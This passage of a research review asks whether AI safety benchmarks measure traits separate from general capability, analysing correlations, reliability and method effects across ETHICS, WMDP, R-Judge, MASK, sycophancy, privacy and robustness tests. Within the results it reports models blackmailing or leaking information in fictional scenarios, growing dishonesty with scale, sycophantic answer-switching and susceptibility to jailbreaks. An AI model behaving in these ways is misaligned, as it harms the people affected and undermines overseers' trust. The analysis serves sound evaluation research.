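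Machine ethics benchmarks show a similar contrast. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise moral considerations, while MACHIAVELLI records how it behaves in text adventure games that offer chances to seek power and do harm. The correlation with general capability is 0.82 for ETHICS and about −0.50 for MACHIAVELLI. Ren and colleagues suggest that knowledge of ethics rises with capability while ethical tendencies may not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each benchmark's correlation with capability.

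Human preference benchmarks, which are often treated as tests of alignment, also correlate with general capability. The correlation is 0.79 for MT-Bench, which scores answers in conversation, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models.

A benchmark's scoring rule can affect its correlation with capability as much as its subject does. When chat models write their own answers to TruthfulQA questions, the share of true answers has a correlation of only 0.33 with capability. A model can do well on that measure by declining to comment. The correlation rises to 0.73 when answers must be both true and informative.

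Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, gives the cleanest example. The Brier score is a common measure of it. In a simplified version that considers only the answer the model picks, let $c$ be the model's confidence and $a(c)$ the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{E\big[(a(c)-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{E\big[a(c)(1-a(c))\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

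where $E$ is the average over questions and a lower total is better. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero for each. But their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, because the second term rewards accuracy.

Across the chat models, a good Brier score on MMLU correlates with MMLU accuracy at 0.96. For the root mean square calibration error, which leaves out the refinement term, the correlation is 0.20. Both are correlations with accuracy on the same test, not with the capability score. For image classifiers, the corresponding correlations are 0.99 and 0.15. The correlation for calibration error varies with the dataset and reaches 0.48 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

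### Robustness and misuse

Benchmarks labelled "robustness" vary widely in how they correlate with general capability. AdvGLUE, which adds typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences to ordinary language tasks, correlates with capability at 0.66. The unaltered tasks already correlate at 0.62, so the alterations hardly make the test more distinct from capability. AdvGLUE++, the harder version that DecodingTrust uses, correlates at 0.46. Scores on three kinds of jailbreak correlate negatively, from −0.28 to −0.43. A suite that averages altered text and jailbreaks into one robustness score therefore combines a test that largely follows capability with one that does not.

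For misuse, the scoring method largely determines the sign of the correlation between safety and capability. WMDP asks questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause mass harm, and Ren and colleagues reversed the score so that knowing less counts as safer. The correlations with capability are −0.88, −0.81 and −0.86 for the three subjects, because more capable models know more in general, including about these subjects. The benchmark is useful for checking whether a developer has removed particular knowledge, but a model can also score well because it knows nothing about any subject.

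These correlations could produce a strong factor by themselves. If two benchmarks share only capability, the correlation between them is roughly the product of their correlations with capability. ETHICS and TruthfulQA would then correlate at 0.82 × 0.81 = 0.66, and ETHICS and WMDP at 0.82 × −0.89 = −0.73. A factor analysis of such benchmarks would yield one large capability factor, with knowledge of ethics at one end and ignorance of weapons at the other.

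The general factor that Petrova and Burden found across 37 behaviours is a less extreme case. It correlates at 0.72 with their capability index, so the two share about 52% of their variance. If the behaviours are linked to capability only through that factor, capability could account for about half of the average correlation between behaviours (0.28 out of 0.54). The rest would need another explanation, such as safety training or the shared judge. But with at most 24 models, the 95% interval for the 0.72 correlation runs from about 0.45 to 0.87, so the shared variance could be anywhere from a fifth to three quarters.

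### One benchmark, four capability correlations

All of Ren and colleagues' chat models date from 2024 or earlier, and their benchmarks mostly involve single answers. Wang and colleagues studied agent benchmarks using newer models, and their results show how much a capability correlation can depend on how a benchmark is scored.

R-Judge's official score for judging its 571 records of agents' actions is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

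$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Unsafe records make up 52.7% of the total. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.690. That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models tested, although all five can distinguish unsafe records from harmless ones to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labeled 97% of the harmless records as safe, more than any other model, but its F1 was only 0.702.

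Wang and colleagues correlated four scores from the same R-Judge responses with MMLU and with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They had complete results for 20 models.

| R-Judge score | What it rewards | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Catching unsafe records with few false alarms | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | The average of recall and specificity | 0.71 | 0.49 |
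| Recall | Catching unsafe records | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Specificity | Clearing harmless records | 0.16 | 0.07 |

R-Judge looks like a capability test when scored by F1, but not when scored by specificity. Neither metric is a good measure alone. For example, a program that always answers "safe" gets perfect specificity.

Balanced accuracy is the most informative of the four. It equals $(1+J)/2$, where $J$ is Youden's J from the previous section, so it ranks the models in the same order as J. Its correlation with MMLU suggests that telling dangerous records from harmless ones depends heavily on general capability. Recall and specificity also depend on how readily a model labels a record dangerous, and they track capability less closely. This would be consistent with discriminability being largely a capability and strictness being largely a choice made in training. HarmBench's weak correlation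 in chat models is also consistent with this, because HarmBench rewards strictness. But 20 models and one record-reading test are weak evidence for a general rule.

### What remains after adjusting for capability

A partial correlation estimates how two scores relate among models of equal capability. For scores $a$ and $b$ and a capability measure $c$, it is

$$r_{ab\cdot c} = \frac{r_{ab} - r_{ac}\,r_{bc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ac}^2)(1-r_{bc}^2)}}$$

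The numerator subtracts the correlation that capability alone would produce. Wang and colleagues used a rank-based version and measured capability as the average of standardised MMLU and GPQA scores.

The first comparison was between the safety scores and success on τ²-bench, in which a model handles customer-service tasks for a shop. Capability correlated with success at 0.60. After adjustment, the correlations with success were −0.09 for R-Judge specificity, 0.16 for InjecAgent (resistance to planted instructions) and −0.23 for AgentHarm (not completing harmful tasks). None is clearly different from zero, as one would hope if the safety scores measure something other than competence. But a panel of this size could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so sizeable correlations in either direction remain possible.

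The second comparison used fictional scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone or leak confidential information. Mistral-Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. More capable models tended to behave less safely, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safe behaviour across 21 models. Among the 20 models that also had task-success scores, capability correlated at 0.60 with task success and −0.41 with safe behaviour. The 95% interval for the difference between these two correlations excludes zero.

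Wang and colleagues then added 19 newer models in two stages. Recalculated on a common capability scale, the correlation was −0.45 for the original 21 models, 0.07 for the new ones, and −0.16 for all 40.

The results do not establish that newer training has broken the link between capability and bad behaviour, because the interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78 and so includes zero. Even the original figure had an interval that reached +0.09. Before the second stage, the researchers predicted in writing that the pooled correlation would lie between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The correlation fell within that range, but its interval included −0.44. Like the apparent trade-off that vanished when the panel grew from seven models to 18, this result is a reason not to read much into one panel.

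Individual models give clearer evidence that capability alone does not determine how safely a model behaves. The models o3-mini, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 have nearly equal capability scores based on MMLU and GPQA, but they behaved safely in 99%, 70% and 19% of the decisions, respectively.

A suite's overall score can seem to depend more on capability. In MultiTrust-X, the suite for models that also read images, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between general capability and overall trustworthiness across 30 models, or 48% shared variance. Some of this overlap arises because the suite's truthfulness tasks include recognising objects and reading scenes, as any test of image understanding would. Most of the suite's narrower scores were weakly correlated with one another, so the overall link with capability may not hold for each of them.

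### Capability or size?

A capability score is itself a principal component, so its meaning is as ambiguous as any other's. In language models, it could largely reflect size. Among Ren and colleagues' base models, the capability score has a rank correlation of 0.97 with training computation. Among the chat models, ETHICS scores correlate with training computation at 0.82, the same as with capability.

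Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate size from ability. The data were the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks, with no safety tests among them. An ordinary factor analysis with five factors gave a first factor that held 72% of the shared variance and was closely related to the number of parameters. Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, lets size feed into each ability:

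$$F_{ik} = w_k \ln n_i + u_{ik}$$

Here $F_{ik}$ is model $i$'s level on ability $k$, $n_i$ is its number of parameters, $w_k$ is the effect of size on that ability, and $u_{ik}$ is the part of that level that size does not explain. The method also stretches the scores near the top and bottom of each test, where improvements look smaller than they are.

The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But stretching the scores without including size gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so nearly all of the change came from the stretching. The new method's average error in predicting results on unseen tasks was smaller than that of a method based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

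In a simpler calculation, Kearns removed the effect of model size from every task. This lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue from 11.7 to 9.3 out of 19. Most of what the tasks have in common therefore remains among models of equal size.

A single capability score may combine several abilities, so a safety benchmark could depend strongly on one of them and still correlate only modestly with the total. R-Judge's balanced accuracy, which correlates at 0.71 with MMLU and 0.49 with GPQA, may be a small example. Wang and colleagues make a related point about their own adjustment, noting that MMLU and GPQA test stored knowledge and measure little of a model's ability to plan or use tools.

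### Do capable models simply get more safety training?

A correlation between safety and capability across models need not mean that one causes the other. Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers may also have put more work into safety. Suppose a benchmark depends only on safety training and correlates with it at 0.9, and safety training correlates with capability at 0.8. The benchmark would then correlate with capability at 0.72, even though capability had no influence on it. Zhang and colleagues explain their ranking in a similar way, attributing the lead of the GPT-4 and Claude models to their developers' work on alignment.

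The base models in Ren and colleagues' study have not had safety training, so they allow a partial test of whether it explains the high correlations. If it did, the correlations should largely vanish in base models. They fall only from about 0.8 to 0.7 for ETHICS and TruthfulQA, and hardly change for sycophancy. Differences in safety training are therefore unlikely to be the main reason why these benchmarks correlate with capability.

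Ren and colleagues say that their analysis does not change markedly with base models, but HarmBench is an exception. For human-written jailbreaks, its correlation with capability is −0.79 in base models and −0.31 in chat models. For direct requests, it is −0.66 and −0.18. A plausible reason is that a weak base model often fails to produce anything harmful enough to count, while a strong one continues the text it is given. Chat training then teaches models of all sizes to refuse, some much more thoroughly than others, so capability predicts the result less well.

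Later models may have moved further in that direction. On a jailbreak test, Wang and colleagues found that capability and safety correlated at 0.08 in their original panel and 0.34 in the expanded one, though the difference was again within the margin of error. The attacks and models differ from those of 2024, so the three figures do not form a proper trend.

A capability correlation thus depends on which models are tested and how developers trained them, as well as on the benchmark itself. If developers began to remove dangerous knowledge from their strongest models, WMDP's negative correlation could shrink or reverse even if its questions stayed the same. Ren and colleagues likewise describe safety properties as changing over time, and they advise researchers to measure the correlations again as new training techniques come into use.

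### How noise can make safety look separate

A low correlation is ambiguous too, because random error weakens every correlation. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that is not random error. If two scores have reliabilities $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}$$

Suppose a safety trait and capability truly correlate at 0.7. If the capability score has a reliability of 0.9 and the safety benchmark has a reliability of only 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.7 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.42. A researcher might conclude that the trait is largely separate from capability, when noise in the benchmark has lowered the correlation.

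Ren and colleagues do not report reliabilities for their safety benchmarks, so measurement noise could explain some of the low correlations. This may be true of MACHIAVELLI, whose scores varied little from model to model. Noise cannot explain the correlations near −0.7 or −0.9, because it pulls correlations towards zero.

Nearly all the reliabilities in Wang and colleagues' split-half comparisons were 0.96 or higher. These comparisons do not measure variation between runs, but the noise they do measure cannot explain why R-Judge specificity correlates with MMLU at only 0.16. The blackmail and leaking scenarios were less reliable, at 0.70. Correcting for that would strengthen the original correlation from −0.44 to about −0.53, and the pooled correlation from −0.16 to about −0.19.

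When the capability measure is noisy, adjusting for it removes only part of capability's effect, and the remaining correlation between two safety benchmarks can be mistaken for a shared safety trait. If two benchmarks share nothing except capability and each correlates with it at 0.8, they correlate with each other at 0.64. Adjusting for a perfect measure of capability would bring that to zero, but adjusting for one with a reliability of 0.7 leaves a correlation of 0.35. Omitting an ability such as planning from the capability measure can have a similar effect.

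### When a skill is part of safety

A benchmark could still measure safety even if its true correlation with general capability were 0.9. An assistant that answers medical questions is safer if it knows which drugs should not be taken together. An agent that cannot recognise a dangerous action will not reliably avoid it. In such cases capability is part of what makes a model safe, and a benchmark that removed its influence would miss part of the construct.

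Ren and colleagues are mainly concerned with where research effort should go. They reason that if a benchmark measures a real safety property and its scores correlate closely with capability, the property will probably improve as models grow, so safety researchers can work on problems that growth will not solve. The property may still be important. They also say that a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good. For example, a benchmark that gave out random scores would have a capability correlation of about zero.

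Because ETHICS scores correlate highly with general capability, a new model's improvement over a smaller predecessor is not evidence that the developer did any separate work on safety. One remedy is to compare safety methods on the same underlying model. Ren and colleagues doubt that this norm will last once a benchmark becomes popular, since developers can raise the score simply by releasing a more capable model. They prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design, such as calibration error, which is essentially the Brier score without the part that rewards accuracy.

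## Do toxicity, bias, truthfulness, privacy and robustness hold up as distinct traits?

If a suite's headings correspond to distinct traits, models should rank more similarly on tests under the same heading than on tests under different headings. Desai and colleagues checked this on 48 benchmarks, after dropping eight that separated the models poorly or ranked them unreliably. The average correlation between benchmarks under the same heading was 0.29 higher for capability headings, such as reasoning, than for safety headings. The gap was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so old, weak models do not explain it. Under bias, refusal and safety detection, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations that were near zero or negative.

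In the same study, Desai and colleagues also used single responses, predicting hidden ones twice for each pair of benchmarks, once with one latent level per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate level for each. Separate levels raised the AUC by 0.012 on average when the two benchmarks shared a capability heading, and by 0.032 when they shared a safety heading.

### What the suites' own tables show

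MultiTrust-X, the suite for models that also read images, is well suited to this test because it divides each of its five dimensions into two parts. Zhang and colleagues report that truthfulness, toxicity and privacy awareness correlate to some extent, perhaps because all three depend on seeing the image accurately. Most other parts correlate only weakly.

The table below gives rank correlations calculated from the suite's published scores for 23 of its 30 models. The 23 exclude the GPT-4 and Claude models, which lead the ranking. "Basic truthfulness" is the half of truthfulness that covers mistakes models make without misleading input, in tasks such as recognising objects and reasoning about scenes.

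| Dimension | Its two halves | Correlation between halves | First half with basic truthfulness | Second half with basic truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Basic truthfulness; resisting misleading input | 0.74 | – | 0.74 |
| Safety | Toxicity; jailbreaks | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Fairness | Stereotypes; bias and preference | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Robustness | Unusual inputs; deliberate attacks | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
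| Privacy | Awareness; leakage | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.08 |

In all four dimensions other than truthfulness, the first half correlates more strongly with basic truthfulness than with the second half of the same dimension. With 23 independent models, chance alone can produce correlations of up to about 0.41, and these models are not all independent, because several are variants of LLaVA. The difference between 0.62 and 0.69 is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the difference between 0.06 and 0.78 for privacy is much harder to explain by chance.

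*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) lists DecodingTrust scores for six models from Microsoft's Phi-3 family and its competitors. Rank correlations calculated from that table are 0.46 between stereotype bias and fairness, 0.94 between privacy and machine ethics, and −0.83 between adversarial robustness and fairness. Six models can produce correlations of 0.81 by chance, so only the correlation between adversarial robustness and fairness deserves much attention, because it is also negative in the original table of eight models. The likely cause is again the way fairness is scored.

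In the original DecodingTrust results, Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 scored best on all three kinds of robustness, while Llama 2 led on toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy and fairness. This would fit a division between traits that reflect skill and traits that reflect training to avoid harm, but the pattern is based on only two models.

TrustLLM's leaderboards are less useful for this purpose. According to *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025), TrustLLM's six measured dimensions have 31 sub-characteristics, many of which draw on more than one dataset but appear as a single value. Checking whether those datasets agree requires the separate results.

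### Toxicity

The best-known toxicity tests, like DecodingTrust's, score how a model continues a text. RealToxicityPrompts uses real prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. ToxiGen focuses on subtler content that obvious filters would miss (Srikantha, Singh and colleagues, *TriEval*, 2026). BOLD supplies sentence openings about different social groups.

Current models rarely fail the older toxicity tests. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, ran 1,000 BOLD prompts on six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and no model's toxicity score exceeded 0.0006. Desai and colleagues stopped collecting data on RealToxicityPrompts and BOLD early for the same reason. These tests cannot show whether toxicity is a distinct trait in current models, because the scores barely vary.

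Other toxicity tests instead measure whether a model recognises toxic or dangerous material. In Civil Comments, for example, the model labels online comments as toxic or not. A model that recognises such material well may still produce it. In MultiTrust-X's toxicity tasks, the open model mPLUG-Owl2 identified risky objects in 91% of cases, against 86% for GPT-4 with vision. Yet mPLUG-Owl2 never refused to describe a sexually explicit or otherwise unsuitable image, while GPT-4 refused 60% of the time.

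Some evidence suggests that toxicity differs from refusal, since the toxicity classifiers in the aiXamine platform barely agreed with Deniz and colleagues' safety ranking. But there is too little data to tell whether toxicity is a distinct trait. Answering that would take several toxicity tests that current models still fail at different rates.

### Bias

Bias has the most data of the five dimensions and the clearest negative result. Bias tests give models very different tasks. WinoBias tests whether a model links pronouns to stereotyped occupations, while CrowS-Pairs compares a model's reactions to two sentences that differ only in the group they mention (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*). BBQ asks questions about short scenes.

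Earlier research on bias distinguished intrinsic measures, taken from the vectors a model uses to represent words, from extrinsic ones, taken from its behaviour in a task. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared the two in hate speech detection and coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to) and found that they did not correlate. A re-analysis, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), used the same words in both kinds of measure and found moderate to high correlations for coreference, but still hardly any for hate speech.

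Two other early studies also had mixed results. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared intrinsic bias measures with bias in classifying people's occupations, using five models. One measure correlated strongly with bias on the task, and CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a strong correlation when both measures used the same dataset but almost none when they used different ones ($r^2 = 0.025$), so some of the agreement had evidently come from the shared data.

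Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, provide a modern comparison. They put five datasets into a common format and gave them to the same ten open models. Each question forced a choice between two options, and the score was the size of the model's preference for one side. The published scores for gender give these rank correlations:

| | StereoSet | RedditBias | BBQ | DiscrimEvalGen |
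|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias | 0.92 | | | |
| BBQ | −0.19 | −0.19 | | |
| DiscrimEvalGen | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.20 | |
| DecodingTrust toxicity | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

With ten models, only the 0.92 correlation between StereoSet and RedditBias is clearly different from zero. These are also the two most similar tests, since both compare a stereotypical sentence with its opposite. In DiscrimEvalGen, models choose who should receive some advantage, and they tended to favour women. In the last dataset, they choose which group probably wrote DecodingTrust's toxic sentences, and they overwhelmingly chose men. The tests therefore differ in both the kind of question and the direction of bias that make a model count as "more biased".

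Measured bias also depends on how the question is framed. A 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek built on Llama had a preference of 0.82 on RedditBias when it compared the two options directly, but only about 0.09 when it judged each one separately.

Some studies treat a model's tendency to pick a neutral answer as a sign of fairness. When Marcuzzi and colleagues added "prefer not to answer" as an option, the models chose it for 80% to nearly 100% of the BBQ questions but for less than 20% of the StereoSet questions. A model that often abstains can still favour stereotypes when it does answer. One Mistral model declined 85% of the BBQ questions and favoured the stereotype by 37 percentage points in the rest.

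Desai and colleagues found the same lack of agreement across many more models. If gender bias were a trait, a model's gender score on BBQ should correlate with its gender score on DecodingTrust. But scores for gender and race from the same benchmark correlated more strongly than scores for the same group from different benchmarks, by an average of 0.72. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models questionnaires written for people and found a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism, which is higher than the correlation between most pairs of bias tests in the table above.

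A lack of spread in scores may explain some of the disagreement among newer models. Bhargava and colleagues found BBQ accuracies between 0.91 and 0.95 for their six models. BBQ's separate bias score had a standard deviation between models of 0.008, well below its typical standard error of 0.026, so the differences were noise and could not meaningfully correlate with other scores. The models do differ in how they treat social groups. The study's new test describes two equally qualified candidates and asks who is likely to be chosen, then who should be. The score is the difference in how often the model treats the candidates equally on the two questions. It ranged from −0.14 for GPT-5.5 to +0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and separated 13 of the 15 pairs of models. Bhargava and colleagues do not argue that this shows the new test measures something the older tests miss.

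So bias, as suites now measure it, is a collection of behaviours on which models do not rank consistently. Relying on one test is therefore risky, though developers sometimes do. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported when it released GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported when it released Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Truthfulness

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) groups hallucination, sycophancy and honesty under truthfulness. That category combines at least four things that should be separated: knowing the facts, resisting popular misconceptions, saying what one believes, and holding to an answer when the user disagrees.

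TruthfulQA targets the second. Its 817 questions are designed to elicit what *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) calls "imitative falsehoods", errors that a model repeats because people often make them. Early results suggested that larger models could do worse because they imitate people better. But scores on the multiple-choice version now rise with general capability, as the previous section showed, so that version is hard to distinguish from a test of knowledge.

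Honesty is much more clearly distinct from knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first asks a model a factual question neutrally to establish its belief, then puts it in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else. The model counts as honest if its statement matches its belief, even if the belief is wrong. The benchmark scores accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the truth. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute, while honesty tended to fall (rank correlation −0.60). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86% on accuracy but 69% on honesty in a similar test.

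This is good evidence that honesty is distinct from knowledge. It is weaker evidence that honesty is one trait, because both results come from the same kind of test. For stronger evidence, a differently designed honesty benchmark would have to rank the models in a similar order.

Tests of sycophancy measure several behaviours, and the reported correlations between them are discouragingly low. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three tests, which measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it echoes the user's opinions, and whether it excessively protects the user's self-image, for example by absolving people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. Syco-bench covers a similar range with four subtests, which test for taking sides, mirroring, favouring a view because of whose it is, and accepting delusions. *PARROT* (2025) reports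 that the correlations between Syco-bench's subtests are below 0.3.

A plausible reason is that abandoning a correct answer depends partly on what the model knows, whereas echoing a political opinion need not. Earlier studies reviewed in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) support the first part, finding that models resist wrong suggestions better on questions they usually get right. Knowledge doesn't fully explain the behavior even on factual questions, since GPT-4 sometimes switched answers after stating 98.9% confidence.

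*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that each sycophancy benchmark fixes its own number of turns and style of objection. Two benchmarks could therefore give different results even if they test the same tendency.

One study, *The Granularity Gap* (2026), links sycophancy to truthfulness directly. Across 8,830 responses from Google's Gemini models, it found a correlation of 0.40 between penalties for sycophancy and for untruthfulness. But one judge gave both penalties in the same step, and 94% of the untruthfulness penalties were at the minimum. The correlation was also calculated across responses rather than models, so it cannot show whether more sycophantic models are less truthful.

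### Privacy

A model can expose private information by reproducing something memorised from its training data or by repeating something it was given in the conversation. The first depends on what was in the training data and how well the model memorised it, and the second depends on whether the model identifies the information as confidential and withholds it, so there is no strong reason to expect the same models to fail at both.

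Desai and colleagues had only two privacy benchmarks, and neither tests the second kind of exposure. PersonalInfoLeak tests whether a model has memorised people's email addresses by prompting for them. They had to drop the version that gives no hint about the address's domain because models' scores on it hardly differed. ConfAIde, as used in the study, compares the model's ratings of how sensitive various kinds of information are with people's ratings, so it tests judgement rather than disclosure. The privacy items in the response-level analysis, all from PersonalInfoLeak, had a strong negative correlation with capability benchmarks, which would make sense if more capable models memorise more addresses or guess them better.

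MultiTrust-X shows that a model can be good at recognising private information but bad at withholding it, or the reverse. Its awareness tasks ask whether an image or a question involves private information, and its leakage tasks test whether the model gives such information away. Among the 23 models, InstructBLIP scored an above-average 58 on awareness but had the worst leakage score, 9. A version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2 scored only 42 on awareness but had the best leakage score, 70. Leakage scores also correlate only weakly with resistance to jailbreaks, at 0.17.

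The leakage half combines both kinds of exposure. Some tasks prompt the model for personal details about celebrities in photographs, which it would have to remember, while others prompt it to read out details in an image or repeat them from earlier in the conversation. For example, Qwen-VL-Plus refused to reveal a password from the conversation, then revealed it when the same request came with an irrelevant picture.

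Privacy awareness and privacy leakage look like separate traits. It is unknown whether leaking memorised data and leaking information from the prompt are also separate, because no study here runs several tests of each on the same models. There is too little data to judge whether privacy as a whole is a distinct trait.

### Robustness

Robustness covers inputs that happen to be unusual and inputs that someone has altered to cause a mistake. Scores on the two kinds of input correlated at 0.88 across the eight models in DecodingTrust's table. Both scores come from ordinary language tasks, so a model that is good at those tasks will tend to do well on both, even if the two kinds of robustness are distinct. In MultiTrust-X, where many of the attacks are small changes to images, the correlation is only 0.45.

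MultiTrust-X's scores for deliberate attacks also correlate at 0.44 with its scores for jailbreaks, which it classifies as part of safety. The attack scores therefore correlate no more strongly with the other half of robustness than with jailbreaks. All three sets of scores might reflect how good a model is overall, since each also correlates with basic truthfulness.

A model can resist altered images for purely technical reasons. In these tests, attackers design the alterations on one model and try them on others. InternVL-Chat and CogVLM resisted better than most, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacks transferred less well to these models because their image-reading components are unusually large. If so, a high score partly reflects how much a model differs from the one used to design the attack.

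The largest dataset on agreement between benchmarks, from Desai and colleagues' study, provides no evidence on robustness, which is not one of its seven safety headings. Smaller datasets suggest that tests of altered text mostly measure skill at the underlying task, but they are not enough to tell whether a separate robustness trait remains after accounting for that skill.

### One name for two traits, and two names for one

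Two naming errors recur in these results. The jangle fallacy, mentioned in the previous section, is treating one trait as two because it has two names. The jingle fallacy is treating two traits as one because they share a name.

BBQ accuracy and DecodingTrust's fairness score illustrate the jingle fallacy. Both count as measures of bias, but BBQ accuracy rises with scores on reasoning benchmarks, as noted earlier. The fairness score correlates more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, and its correlation with knowledge benchmarks is negative. Desai and colleagues suggest that this is because the fairness task involves predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as age, education, race and gender. A model that knows more about real inequalities may make predictions that differ more between groups, and so score worse. BBQ accuracy would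 therefore tend to improve as models become more capable, while the fairness score would tend to get worse.

TruthfulQA is the best example of the jangle fallacy. It appears under "reliability" in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024), under "truthfulness" in other work and under "knowledge" in Stanford's HELM. The evidence favours "knowledge". Desai and colleagues grouped its multiple-choice form with MMLU and two other knowledge tests. Giving each benchmark in that group its own latent level raised predictive AUC by only 0.002, compared with 0.062 for refusal and over-refusal benchmarks, which clearly need separate levels.

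A high correlation does not prove a jangle error, though. The strong correlation between privacy and machine ethics in the Phi-3 table could come from developers training carefully for both. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need models trained for only one of the two.

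## How much of the structure comes from response formats and judges?

Two safety scores can correlate partly because their benchmarks share an answer format or use the same kind of judge, meaning a program or language model that labels responses as safe or unsafe. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix can separate this effect, called method variance, from correlation due to the traits themselves.

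### How a shared method raises a correlation

Suppose that a model's score on a test depends on a trait, on the method of testing and on chance. If the traits are unrelated to the methods, two tests that share a method correlate at

$$r_{jk} = \lambda_j\lambda_k\,\phi + \mu_j\mu_k$$

Here $\lambda$ is a test's loading on its trait, $\phi$ is the correlation between the two traits, and $\mu$ is a test's loading on the shared method. If the tests use unrelated methods, the last term is zero.

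Let bias and truthfulness correlate at 0.2 as traits, and let each test load 0.6 on its trait. With unrelated methods, the scores correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.07. If both tests also load 0.6 on one shared method, the correlation rises by 0.36 to 0.43. Measuring both traits by both methods gives the full matrix:

| | Bias, multiple choice | Bias, free response | Truthfulness, multiple choice |
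|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, free response | 0.36 | | |
| Truthfulness, multiple choice | 0.43 | 0.07 | |
| Truthfulness, free response | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

The two values of 0.36 are the correlations between tests of the same trait by different methods, called convergent correlations. Campbell and Fiske required these to be clearly above zero, higher than the correlations between tests that share neither trait nor method, and higher than those between tests that share only a method. This matrix fails the last requirement because 0.36 is less than 0.43.

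A principal component analysis of the matrix would mislead in two ways. The first component weights all four tests equally and explains 47% of the variance, compared with 38% if the methods had no effect. The second component contrasts multiple choice with free response, but it would contrast bias with truthfulness if the methods had no effect.

A response format or judge changes the correlations between benchmarks only if it affects some models more than others. If a judge takes five points off every model's score, standardising the scores removes the deduction. But if it misclassifies one developer's cautious phrasing as refusal, that developer's models get higher scores on every test of harmful requests that it grades.

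In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose a multitrait-multimethod framework for language models, in which the "methods" are changes such as paraphrasing the prompt or lengthening the conversation. They point out that single-score leaderboards implicitly treat the method's contribution as zero. But their own grid of nine existing metrics only partly crosses traits with methods. It has five measures of how unstable a model's answers are but only one of whether a model covers both sides of a contested issue, so it cannot separate trait from method for the second trait.

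### Three factors and their judges

The three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found in eight safety benchmarks line up with the way each benchmark is scored:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | A language model judges the response |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A program looks for set phrases |
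| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | A trained classifier labels the response |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | A program measures similarity to reference answers |

There are 210 ways to divide eight benchmarks into a group of four and two pairs. Only one puts the four benchmarks with language-model judges together and pairs the two that use phrase matching. The match between the factors and the scoring methods is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, but it does not prove that the scoring methods caused the factors. Benchmark designers choose a scoring method to suit the content, so benchmarks with similar content may be scored in similar ways.

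Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not discuss this match. They scored each benchmark with the judge its makers prescribe, as most researchers would, so trait and method are confounded. Their analysis of individual items uses the same labels, so it cannot separate the two either.

The five benchmarks that test refusal of harmful requests show the problem best. They split across the three factors exactly as their scoring methods differ, whereas they should group together if they measured one trait regardless of method. Differences in the requests could also explain the split.

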